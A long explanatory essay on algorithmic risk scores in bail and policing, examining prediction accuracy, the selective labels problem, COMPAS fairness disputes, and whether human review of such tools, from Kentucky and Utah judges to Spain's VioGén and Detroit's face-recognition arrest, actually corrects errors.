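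All these tools are old by the standards of 2026, and none predicts especially well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one defendant who goes on to offend and one who does not, a tool with a score of 0.7 gives the first a higher risk score about seven times in ten. That may still be better than a tired judge, but it means the tool misclassifies many people.

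### What detained people would have done

Every such comparison faces what researchers call the selective labels problem. Courts learn whether released people commit offences, but nobody observes what detained people would have done if released, so a judge's records don't show which detentions prevented a crime and which were unnecessary.

The problem also affects the calculation about the 200 people with high scores. Suppose courts released only 100 of them, and police rearrested 30. The figure of 60 is correct only if the other 100 would have been rearrested at the same rate. The true figure could be anywhere from 30, if none of them would have been rearrested, to 130, if all of them would have been. If judges detained them because they had threatened witnesses, 60 is probably too low. If they were in jail only because they could not afford bail, it could be too high.

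Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the fact that the courts assigned cases to judges almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour they know, and let the algorithm pick ten of them to jail. Because the two judges see similar defendants, the researchers can then compare misconduct among the remaining 80 with misconduct among the strict judge's 80, without guessing what anyone in jail would have done.

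This method provides no evidence about people whom even the most lenient judges detained. For these people, the researchers had to run simulations under different assumptions about what the judges had seen that was missing from the data. The claim that an algorithm could jail far fewer people depends more on such assumptions, because jailing fewer people would involve releasing people like these.

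Angelova and colleagues also relied on nearly random assignment. For defendants below a given risk score, they compared each judge's release rate with the misconduct rate among the people she released. They then extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everybody, to estimate how the whole group would have behaved. They repeated this for many scores to compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate.

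The method seems reasonable in a city where judges released 83% of defendants, because the trend does not have to be extended far. Several ways of extending it gave similar results. Without such a method, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the detained people would all have behaved well or all have behaved badly.

The problem also affects how developers build the tools. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, used 90,732 Pennsylvania cases to train models that predict whether defendants will miss court. Only 0.01% of people denied bail missed court, because they were in jail. A model trained on these outcomes without correction will learn that the defendants judges trusted least are the most likely to appear.

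Developers can instead assume that everyone in detention would have missed court, leave detained people out of the data, leave them out but give more weight to released people who resemble them, or assign them the outcomes of similar released people. Steging and Zbiegień tried all five approaches. Each depends on an assumption that nobody can check, and the choice of approach sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of model did. The man's score could therefore rise or fall depending on what a developer assumed about how other detained people would have behaved.

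Developers who delegate this work to a language model should be careful. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. They tested whether the code would account for how past decisions affected the data. For instance, a child may look low-risk in the data only because social workers helped the family.

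Without a hint, none of the code from the six older models allowed for this in child welfare, and only 23% of the answers from the five newer ones did. Another 57% of the newer models' answers mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not solve it in the code. When the researchers specified what to predict, the necessary assumption and the method, 99% to 100% of the code was right, so the models could do the work reliably only for someone who already knew what to ask for.

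### Language models on legal questions

Judges have to apply the law as well as predict behaviour, and recent language models apply it very well. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The versions of the case varied in whether precedent favoured upholding or reversing the conviction, and in whether the defendant regretted the war or mocked the court. GPT-4o mostly followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges were swayed by his character and gave precedent little weight.

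A second experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case about a car accident. The question was which state's law applied, and so whether a cap on damages protected the driver. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. Newer models have since overtaken both models.

The judges' 48% may not all have been mistakes. In half the versions, the answer depended on which state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, a standard that leaves room for discretion. Posner and Saran also raise the possibility that judges sometimes depart from formal law for good reasons, and that the law develops partly in this way. However, sympathy did not explain the judges' choices in the car case, and their rulings looked rather random, which makes them harder to defend as wise.

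Despite these results, Posner does not want to replace judges. In an April 2026 lecture, he observed that law students also follow rules rigidly and that few people would want them as judges (*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, University of Chicago Law School's account of the lecture). When a case is close enough to toss a coin, he wants a human to toss it "so we can argue about it".

Neither experiment tested bail. A language model that applies the law perfectly could still wrongly predict whether the man will offend. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o and two other models to predict rearrest for 1,000 Florida defendants. The models did no better than laypeople or COMPAS, a commercial American risk score, and predicted too many rearrests.

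Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones could do. But newer models might not improve much on the same task, because each description contained only a few facts, such as age, charge and criminal record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly argue that machine learning generally gains most from rich data such as text and images. It would be more interesting to compare the judge with a current model that read the man's whole file. Researchers would still have to deal with the missing outcomes of people in jail to find out whether the model was more accurate.

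### The COMPAS dispute

A score that is more accurate overall may still make more of its mistakes at one group's expense. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants high-risk but only 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 47.7% of white defendants low-risk but only 28.0% of Black defendants.

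Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that among people labelled high-risk, similar proportions of each group reoffended. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that both sides were right, because they used different measures, which cannot both be equal across groups that reoffend at different rates.

Suppose, for example, that police rearrest 30% of people with a high score and 10% of people with a low score in each of two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people. The score is then equally calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups. But more people in group A than in group B have high scores.

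| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 400 people, 120 rearrested | 100 people, 30 rearrested |
| Low score | 600 people, 60 rearrested | 900 people, 90 rearrested |
| High scores among people not rearrested | 280 of 820 (34%) | 70 of 880 (8%) |
| Low scores among people rearrested | 60 of 180 (33%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |

If courts detain everyone with a high score, a harmless person in group A is about four times as likely to go to jail as a harmless person in group B. A developer could narrow this gap by using a finer score and a higher threshold for group A. But then courts would detain some people in group B while releasing people in group A with the same estimated risk, and those detained could reasonably complain.

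Supporters of algorithms can point out that this arithmetic applies to judges too. If a judge is right equally often about the people she detains in each group, she will usually also jail a larger share of the harmless people in the group with the higher rearrest rate, though her errors are harder to count. This is a good answer to the claim that a human judge would avoid the conflict. But it does not show which kind of equality the law should prefer, and it takes the rearrest rates as given.

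### Rearrest is not the same as crime

Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police sometimes arrest innocent people. Rearrest rates also depend on how heavily police patrol a district. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, notes that racial profiling influences prior arrests, a common input to risk scores. The bias can therefore affect both the facts that produce a score and the rearrest data that researchers use to check it, so a score that tests as accurate could mostly be predicting where police will look for crime.

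Other measures have similar flaws. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of the RisCanvi tool in Catalan prisons, points out that people who return to prison have not always reoffended.

The best answer from those who focus on outcomes is to use events that depend less on the police, such as missed court dates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies that do this. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates and when they counted only new violent offences.

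This largely upholds the finding that many judges predict badly, but it does less to justify detention. A missed hearing is easier to measure than a crime but usually matters much less, and a text message the day before might prevent it. A state that jailed the man for two months because he might forget a hearing would have trouble showing that detention was necessary.

### Judges have several aims

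A judge may understand the risk and still release a man with a high score for another reason, for example because he is his mother's only carer. A researcher who sees only the release and a later arrest would count the judge's decision as a mistake. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem, because the calculation leaves out something the judge was trying to achieve.

The bail studies reduce this problem by using data from places where the law gives judges a narrow task. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so a judge who also took a defendant's mother into account was going beyond what the law allowed. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether judges' concern for defendants' jobs or marriages could explain their results, and it could not.

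That answer does not apply to sentencing, where judges also consider punishment and deterrence, or to European bail hearings, where detention has to be proportionate for the particular person. A supporter of algorithms could ask legislators to list every aim and its weight for software to apply, which would at least make the weighting transparent. But legislators would have to decide in advance how many days of a mother's care are worth one prevented theft, and the list would probably omit whatever mattered in the next unusual case.

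A more modest proposal is to let the algorithm estimate the risk and leave the other aims to the judge. This fits the evidence better, because judges have done badly at prediction. Whether it works depends on how judges respond to the score.

### Evidence about a group

The man can also object that the figure of 30 in 100 is about other people. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, made a similar objection when he argued that a judge's use of his COMPAS score at sentencing violated his right to an individualised sentence. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider such scores if they receive written warnings (*How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, 2025). One warning is that the tool compares defendants with a national sample and that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.

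The outcome camp can reply that judges also generalise from groups of people. A judge who releases a man because he has a steady job assumes that people with steady jobs tend to stay out of trouble. Even a threat to a witness is evidence of danger partly because people who make threats sometimes carry them out. The judge's groups are smaller and vaguer than the software's, and usually nobody has counted how often she is right about them.

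This reply seems correct about prediction. "Individual" evidence mostly puts a person in a narrower group, and it helps only if the extra detail is informative. Apparently, the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm used informative details, while most of the others were distracted by irrelevant ones. The reply doesn't address the moral version of the objection, which is that the state should hold people responsible for what they have done, not for what others like them did.

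Treating a score as a fact about the man is also difficult in practice, because several models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about one person. The study of RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, examines this problem, which is known as predictive multiplicity. If one model rates a prisoner high-risk and an equally good one rates him low-risk, it is hard to justify keeping him in prison because an official happened to buy the first. The study proposes a "lowest-risk policy", whose name suggests giving the prisoner the benefit of the doubt.

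Judges are arbitrary in a similar way. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes models that imitate the decisions of a single judge. Models that fitted one judge well made many more errors when applied to two of that judge's colleagues. A defendant's freedom may therefore depend on which judge is on duty. A court can hardly ask ten judges to hear the same defendant, but it can run ten models on the defendant's file and see whether they agree.

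## The view that a human reviewer can give false assurance

People who want a human to decide and people who want the best prediction can often accept the same compromise, in which software gives a score and a judge considers it before deciding. Some critics think this arrangement can leave defendants worse off than not requiring a human decision. They worry that officials and the public stop questioning the software once a judge is involved, even if the judge rarely notices its errors.

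### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) sorts 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals by the type of human oversight they require. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 require officials to keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably.

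A court could easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by paying a clerk to click "confirm" on every detention order. The rule also doesn't cover most of the systems that people complain about, because judges and social workers already make the final decisions there. Some laws with this rule let people request human review after the decision, but that is too late to prevent the harm.

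Discretion helps only if officials can tell when the software is wrong. Green reviews research suggesting that they usually can't, and that explaining a score can make people trust it when it is wrong. The texts that demand "meaningful" review don't define it precisely, but they tend to require a reviewer who can disagree with the system, understands it and weighs all other relevant factors. Judges can already disagree with risk scores, but on Green's reading of the evidence, doing so has mostly made their decisions worse.

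The requirement for human review is harmful, rather than just useless, because of how governments and vendors use it. Northpointe admitted that COMPAS could make mistakes and said staff should override it where appropriate. Austria's public employment service praised an algorithm for its objectivity and precision in assessing job seekers, then told critics that it was a mere "second opinion" for a human to review. Both could take credit for the algorithm's accuracy and answer complaints by pointing to the human reviewer.

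Green finds similar reasoning in the Loomis case. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS because judges keep their discretion, then upheld Loomis's sentence, finding that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and should have to be good enough to use in sentencing if it does. This is a little unfair, since a score could make no difference to Loomis and still matter in other cases. But the court's warnings to judges did not improve the tool.

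Green's argument is weakest on what would have happened without the promise of human review. The promise does harm if a government would otherwise have dropped a bad system, but if it would have let the system decide alone, even a poor reviewer may help a few people. Green's examples show officials using the promise to defend their systems, but they seldom show that a system would have been dropped without it. Loomis is the best example because the court made human discretion a condition of using the score.

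Better reviewers would address only part of the argument. Even if they caught every error in a system that police use to track people at protests, the police would still be tracking protesters, and the system's good record would make it harder to oppose.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can be blamed even if they had little control over what went wrong, and that this protects the system and its makers.

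Green's main example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong face-recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed "sloppy" detective work, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had already admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, because they chose to use a tool with a known weakness on Black faces in a city with a large Black population.

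The detective could still have checked where the man was at the time of the theft. Excusing whoever signs would give them less reason to check, so it seems better to hold both the detective and the chief responsible. Green's criticism is convincing where only the person at the bottom answers for the mistake. A bail judge could easily end up in that position, because she signs the order but did not choose the risk score and may not be able to find out how it works.

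### "Human in the loop" as a sales claim

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares vague promises of human oversight with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green their products are. Humanwashing means mentioning a human to make an AI system look as good as possible, without disclosing the system's possible downsides.

They think the word "loop" adds to the confusion. When someone operates a robot remotely, its sensors send information to the operator and the operator sends instructions back, so there is a loop. But someone whose colleagues keep them "in the loop" about a project receives information, and nobody normally expects them to act on it. A vendor can truthfully claim that a judge is in the loop, and the public may think she directs the system as an operator directs a robot, when her role is closer to that of the colleague who is kept informed.

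Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who hears the phrase to ask whether the human is helping to train the system or taking part in its decisions. If the human is taking part in decisions, they advise asking what difference the human makes and what evidence there is for it.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, points out that restrictions on solely automated decisions also give organisations an incentive to involve a human. The report is referring to significant involvement, but organisations would spend less on a token reviewer.

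Adding a human reviewer can also deprive the person affected of some rights. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision applies only if the decision is solely automated. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision. People affected by such decisions have just as much reason to want an explanation.

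### Justifying the system first

Green proposes that governments first decide whether to use a system at all. An agency would have to justify its use in a written report, and could not use the system until the public or an elected body had reviewed and approved the report. Green does not want to reject every algorithm, or to remove the human and let the software decide.

Green would ban police facial recognition and predictive policing outright, because neither greater accuracy nor better oversight would make them just. Risk scores for bail face similar criticism, but Green does not list them among the uses to ban.

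For other systems, the agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far the evidence supports trusting the software. Where a decision needs little discretion and the software is trustworthy, Green would rely mainly on the software, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. A program that calculates prisoners' release dates might qualify. Bail decisions need a lot of discretion, so by default Green would have judges make them without a risk score. Even a trustworthy score could be added only if rigorous research showed that it improved judges' decisions.

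That research would begin with laboratory experiments in which members of the public use the software, since these are quick and put no defendant at risk. Judges would then try it in a laboratory too. If the agency adopted the system, it would have to keep monitoring its use, for instance by checking whether judges overrode the score more often for one racial group than for another.

For the public review, Green suggests copying a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council considers the departments' reports at a public meeting.

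This would require much more of a court than Article 27 of the AI Act, under which a court must describe its human oversight but need not prove that it works. The public vote is probably the weakest part of the plan. People awaiting trial are few and unpopular, and a council might readily approve a score that would lead to some of them being jailed needlessly. It would be safer to leave that decision to a regulator or court with a duty to apply their rights.

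A complete ban on police use of facial recognition would probably have prevented the arrest of the man in the running case. But it would also stop police from using a clear photograph to find an armed robber. The argument for a ban is stronger for cameras that scan crowds than for searches for one suspect, where forbidding arrests based on a match alone would remove much of the danger.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

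The Amsterdam court also had to decide whether Uber's human reviewers had any real effect on its decisions. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said its software only flagged suspected fraud, and that two members of its risk team then had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 a lower court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

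The appeal court disagreed in April 2023 about three of the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, reports that Uber had not shown the team's work in Krakow to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently. The other driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver first, which BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

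The court gave much more weight to whether Uber had talked to the driver than to its use of two reviewers. It also expected Uber to show what its reviewers had done, which seems right because a driver can't find out what happened in an office in Krakow. An interview is still fairly weak proof of meaningful review, since the interviewer may have made up their mind beforehand.

A decision with no human reviewer is easier to recognise. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over other account closures in which it found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber denies that it ever automated permanent closures and plans to appeal, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

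Regulators and other courts have described what meaningful human review requires. European data protection guidance says the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch authority's 2025 guidance adds that reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm ignored, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Shoosmiths describe an Austrian ruling that gave weight to training staff to assess cases independently, keeping records and discussing results with the people concerned. Shoosmiths themselves say review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent".

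In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights does not accept a human's "mere presence" as sufficient. It wants the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, proposes three tests: controllability, authority and contestability.

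The last of these concerns both the reviewer and the person affected, who needs to know that AI played a part, understand enough to challenge it, and have somewhere effective to take the challenge.

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Shoosmiths note that a minister can specify activities that fall inside or outside that definition. A government could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping, or to count its own rubber-stamping as meaningful involvement.

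### Two hearings for the same man

According to these sources, a reviewer needs competence as well as information, time, independence and authority, and there should be a record of what the reviewer did. Many of the sources concern companies or welfare offices, but Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* explains that the Dutch authority's consultation draft also covered the Law Enforcement Directive. Someone facing jail should get at least as strong a review as an Uber driver.

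Suppose the detained man could come before either of two judges. The first has four minutes and sees only his score. The second has his file and the reasons behind the score, and sees him in person.

| | Four minutes and a score | The file, the reasons and the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Information | His name, the charge and a number | The evidence, the facts that raised his score, and his own account |
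| Time | The next case is already waiting | She can finish reading, or adjourn briefly if something is missing |
| Competence | She knows bail law but not what the score measures | She also knows that the score counts every rearrest alike |
| Independence | She has little except the score to go on | She writes down a provisional view before looking at the score |
| Authority | She may reject the score | She may reject the score |
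| Record | A signature | Her reasons, including why she followed or rejected the score |

Both judges have the same legal power. Either hearing would satisfy a law that requires only a human decision, though in Europe the first might well breach the right to be heard in person.

The man might tell the second judge that he was at a clinic with his mother when the theft happened, and she could have someone call the clinic. The first judge would have no reason to call, and the score cannot help her because it estimates what he will do if released, not whether he was rightly arrested. If the clinic confirmed his story, his score would hardly matter.

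The second hearing takes more of a judge's time. If a court has 30 defendants a day, four minutes each takes two hours in total, while 40 minutes each takes 20 hours. Without more judges, some of those defendants would wait in a cell for the longer hearing. A government that promises meaningful review but doesn't pay for it may therefore get rushed hearings, long detention, or both.

### Repairing the safeguard

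Defenders of the requirement can reply that a weak safeguard should be repaired rather than abolished, just as we keep defence lawyers even though some have too many clients. The CAIDP, a policy organisation that commented on the Dutch draft, wants human intervention to be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable", and wants reviewers to have their organisation's support.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish human review, but Green does not want to. Green and the defenders of human review disagree mainly about what should happen before anyone knows whether the review works. Defenders would often let a court use the score with a judge in charge, and improve the judge's working conditions as problems appear. Green would keep the score out of the courtroom until the court had evidence that judges could oversee it. For a decision to jail someone, requiring evidence first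 seems better, because otherwise defendants are the ones harmed if the review fails.

Green accepts that some changes look promising, such as making people reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Training may also help, although it does not eliminate automation bias. Some agencies require staff who override a score to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval. This could easily backfire, because agreeing is less work if a judge has to explain herself only when she disagrees. She should have to give reasons whether or not she follows the algorithm.

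Green also doubts that human review can be improved enough. Agencies usually buy software because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves. This is a serious problem when the reviewer has only the software's inputs, but less so when she also has information the software lacks, such as the affected person's account of where he was.

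A change to human review should have to improve decisions, and counting how often judges disagree with the software does not show whether it does. Some official guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. Constant agreement is a useful warning sign, but a required rate of disagreement would be a bad target. Suppose a system wrongly recommends detention in 10 of every 100 cases, and two judges each reject 10 of its recommendations. The first judge rejects exactly the 10 wrong ones. The second rejects 10 at random, so on average she corrects one mistake and makes nine new ones, leaving 18 wrong decisions.

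A court could run a better test with practice files. Some would contain a score based on another person's convictions, an error that a judge should notice by comparing the score with the file. Judges would review the files under the time limits of a normal morning, and the court would count how many planted errors they caught and how many sound scores they wrongly rejected. The court should also decide beforehand how many missed errors would make it stop using the score, because once it has bought the software it will be tempted to call almost any result a pass.

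## Whether human reviewers correct the machine's errors

A court has good reason to have a judge review a risk score if the two together decide better than either would alone, which is a hard test to pass. If they do better than the score alone but worse than the judge alone, the court should drop the score. If they do better than the judge alone but worse than the score alone, the judge's changes are making the decisions worse.

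A detained person may care more about whether the reviewer catches the most serious errors, such as jailing someone the police have mistaken for another person, than about the average quality of decisions. A reviewer could catch all of those errors and still make the average decision slightly worse.

### Forty releases

Suppose the system would detain all 200 defendants with the same high score, and a judge reviews their files and releases 40. Police rearrest 30 of every 100 people with this score, so if she had chosen the 40 at random, police would rearrest about 12 of them. Her review adds accuracy only if police rearrest fewer than that among the 40 she releases.

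| Rearrests among the 40 released | People spared a needless detention | Rearrests that detention still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 22 | 42 |
| 12 (names from a hat) | 28 | 48 |
| 6 | 34 | 54 |

Drawing names would spare 28 people a needless stay in jail, which may be well worth doing. But it would only reduce the number of people the court detains, without improving how the court chooses them.

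It is hard to assess a single judge because the results may be due to luck. Choosing names at random would produce nine or fewer rearrests about one time in six, so nine rearrests is weak evidence that a judge chooses better than chance. Seven or fewer would happen by chance only about 4 times in 100.

Like the score, the table gives every rearrest equal weight, so it would not show that a judge was good at keeping the most dangerous defendants in jail.

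### Judges who see a risk score

Kentucky's judges already had risk scores before June 2011, when a new law required them to consider the scores and recommended against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied the law's effects in more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only a little, and over time they went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased.

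According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the software's bail recommendation. It rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%, because judges often departed from the recommendation.

The recommendation still had some influence. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared cases on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk, before and after the law changed. In borderline cases, the recommendation made judges 30% to 40% more likely to set lenient bail. Judges had already used the scores in about 80% of cases, so new information explains little of this effect. Albright thinks the recommendation made judges more lenient because, if a recommended release goes wrong, some of the blame falls on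 whoever designed the recommendation. If so, a recommendation to detain might also protect a judge from blame for jailing someone.

Among people with low or moderate scores, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by about 17 percentage points for white defendants and 9 for Black defendants. Across the state, judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says, but most of the gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for everyone. This may be why Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for regional trends.

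Virginia used risk scores in sentencing, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that courts diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion based on their scores. The scores did affect sentencing, since people who just qualified for diversion received sentences about 23% shorter than people who just missed the cut-off. But nonviolent offenders as a group were no less likely to go to prison or jail than before, and there was no robust evidence that they reoffended less.

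Some of the judges' departures from the score were probably deliberate. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Using the scores raised young defendants' chance of prison or jail by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed the score every time, the increase would have been 15 points.

Judges also departed from the scores in ways that are harder to defend. They were more likely to be lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores, and racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence.

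#### Two randomised trials

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 first hearings from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Researchers chose at random the cases in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses a defendant's age and criminal history. This separates the effect of the score from the effects of other changes, which studies of a change in the law can fail to do.

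The judge's decision matched the score's recommendation in about 70% of cases where the judge had not seen it and about 75% where the judge had. The two would therefore have agreed most of the time even if the judge had never seen the recommendation.

Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. But the judge did better than the score alone, which was needlessly harsh, and better than a language model of the time. The judge therefore protected defendants from a poor tool, but they would have had the same protection if the county had not bought it.

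*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a first analysis of the same trial, also found little overall effect. But it found some sign that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated risky. Such opposite effects can offset each other in an average.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial of the same tool, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Utah's judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without seeing the defendant or hearing from a lawyer. When the tool recommended release without cash bail, judges demanded cash about 80% of the time if they had not seen the recommendation and about 72% of the time if they had.

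Here the software was more lenient than the judges, whereas in Wisconsin it was harsher. Human review of the same tool can therefore increase liberty in one place and reduce it in another. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have reoffended. A Utah judge with the same worry has a reason to require cash bail whatever the score.

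In Utah cases where the tool would have recommended release but judges had not seen its recommendation, police rearrested 14.0% of the people judges required to post cash bail and 9.8% of those they released without bail. The judges may have noticed something useful in the files, but cash bail might itself cause some reoffending, for instance if people lose their jobs while trying to raise the money. Imai and colleagues warn that these raw rates cannot show how often judges were right.

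They also question what counts as an error. A risk score estimates what a person will do if the court does nothing, not whether bail or detention would change that behaviour. Some people will stay out of trouble either way, some will reoffend either way, and some may do worse because of the court's decision. A reviewer who could tell these groups apart would be useful even if the score predicted rearrest perfectly.

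In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on algorithms, and think this should calm fears about automation bias. That seems reasonable for American judges, who have their own views on bail and face the consequences of their decisions. But many of their departures from the score made no measurable improvement, so the finding does not show that they are correcting errors. It also may not apply to officials in other jobs.

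### Spanish police and the VioGén rating

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer enters answers to a questionnaire, and the system produces a rating that influences how much protection the woman gets. Officers may change the rating, but officials said that police accept it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

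Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure and concludes that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. reframe[Tech] traces the 95% to a 2014 study, so it may not describe what officers do now. The Wisconsin trial also suggests that some of this agreement would happen without the software. Police could measure how much by having officers rate a sample of cases before they see the system's answer.

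Partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed since 2007. A judicial review examined 98 of the killings and found that the system had rated the woman at negligible or low risk in 55 of them. Human reviewers most need to catch errors like these, but officers change only one rating in 20, which leaves them few chances to do so.

It is hard to say how many of those women an attentive officer could have saved. About 14% of the women whom VioGén rated at low risk later reported further harm, so if an officer raised the ratings of 100 low-rated women at random, about 14 of them would be women who needed it. As with the judge's 40 releases, the officer has to do better than that 14% to add accuracy. Unlike a needless detention, which puts someone in jail, a needless upgrade uses up police time.

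The woman herself might notice a mistake, since she knows things about the man that the questionnaire may not ask about, but only 35% of the women in the Eticas audit knew their rating. In January 2025, the government announced a major overhaul of the system after questions about its effectiveness, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

### Arrests after a wrong face match

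In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match. It concluded that basic police work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos, would have cleared most of them before they were arrested. Reporters have since described more cases, including that of Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025 although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described.

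The true number is probably higher, because police don't always tell defendants that they used face recognition, and a defendant who pleads guilty may never find out. The count also can't be converted into an error rate without knowing how many searches police ran and how many led to the right person.

Green's example, the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, involved many human checks. In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop. An examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a still from the security footage through a face-recognition system and sent Detroit police a report with Williams's old driving-licence photograph. The report carried a warning in capital letters that it was only a lead and not grounds for arrest.

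A Detroit detective then put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She picked Williams, but she had not been there during the theft and had only watched the same footage. The software had selected Williams because he looked like the man in the footage, so it is not surprising that she thought so too. Her choice appeared to confirm the software's match but added little independent evidence.

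Relying on the detective's paperwork, which presented the contractor's choice as an identification, a magistrate then signed an arrest warrant. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and daughters. Nobody had asked him where he was during the theft. He had posted a video that evening while driving home from work.

The detectives who interviewed Williams the next day were the first people to compare him in person with the still. He held the picture next to his face, and one of them said the computer must have got it wrong. Even so, he stayed in custody until that evening, about 30 hours after his arrest. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

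An examiner, a witness, a detective and a magistrate all had a chance to stop Williams's arrest, but each relied on the same blurred footage or on what the previous person had written. The AI Act's two-person check might have failed in the same way. Asking Williams where he had been would have been more useful than getting a third opinion on whether his face matched.

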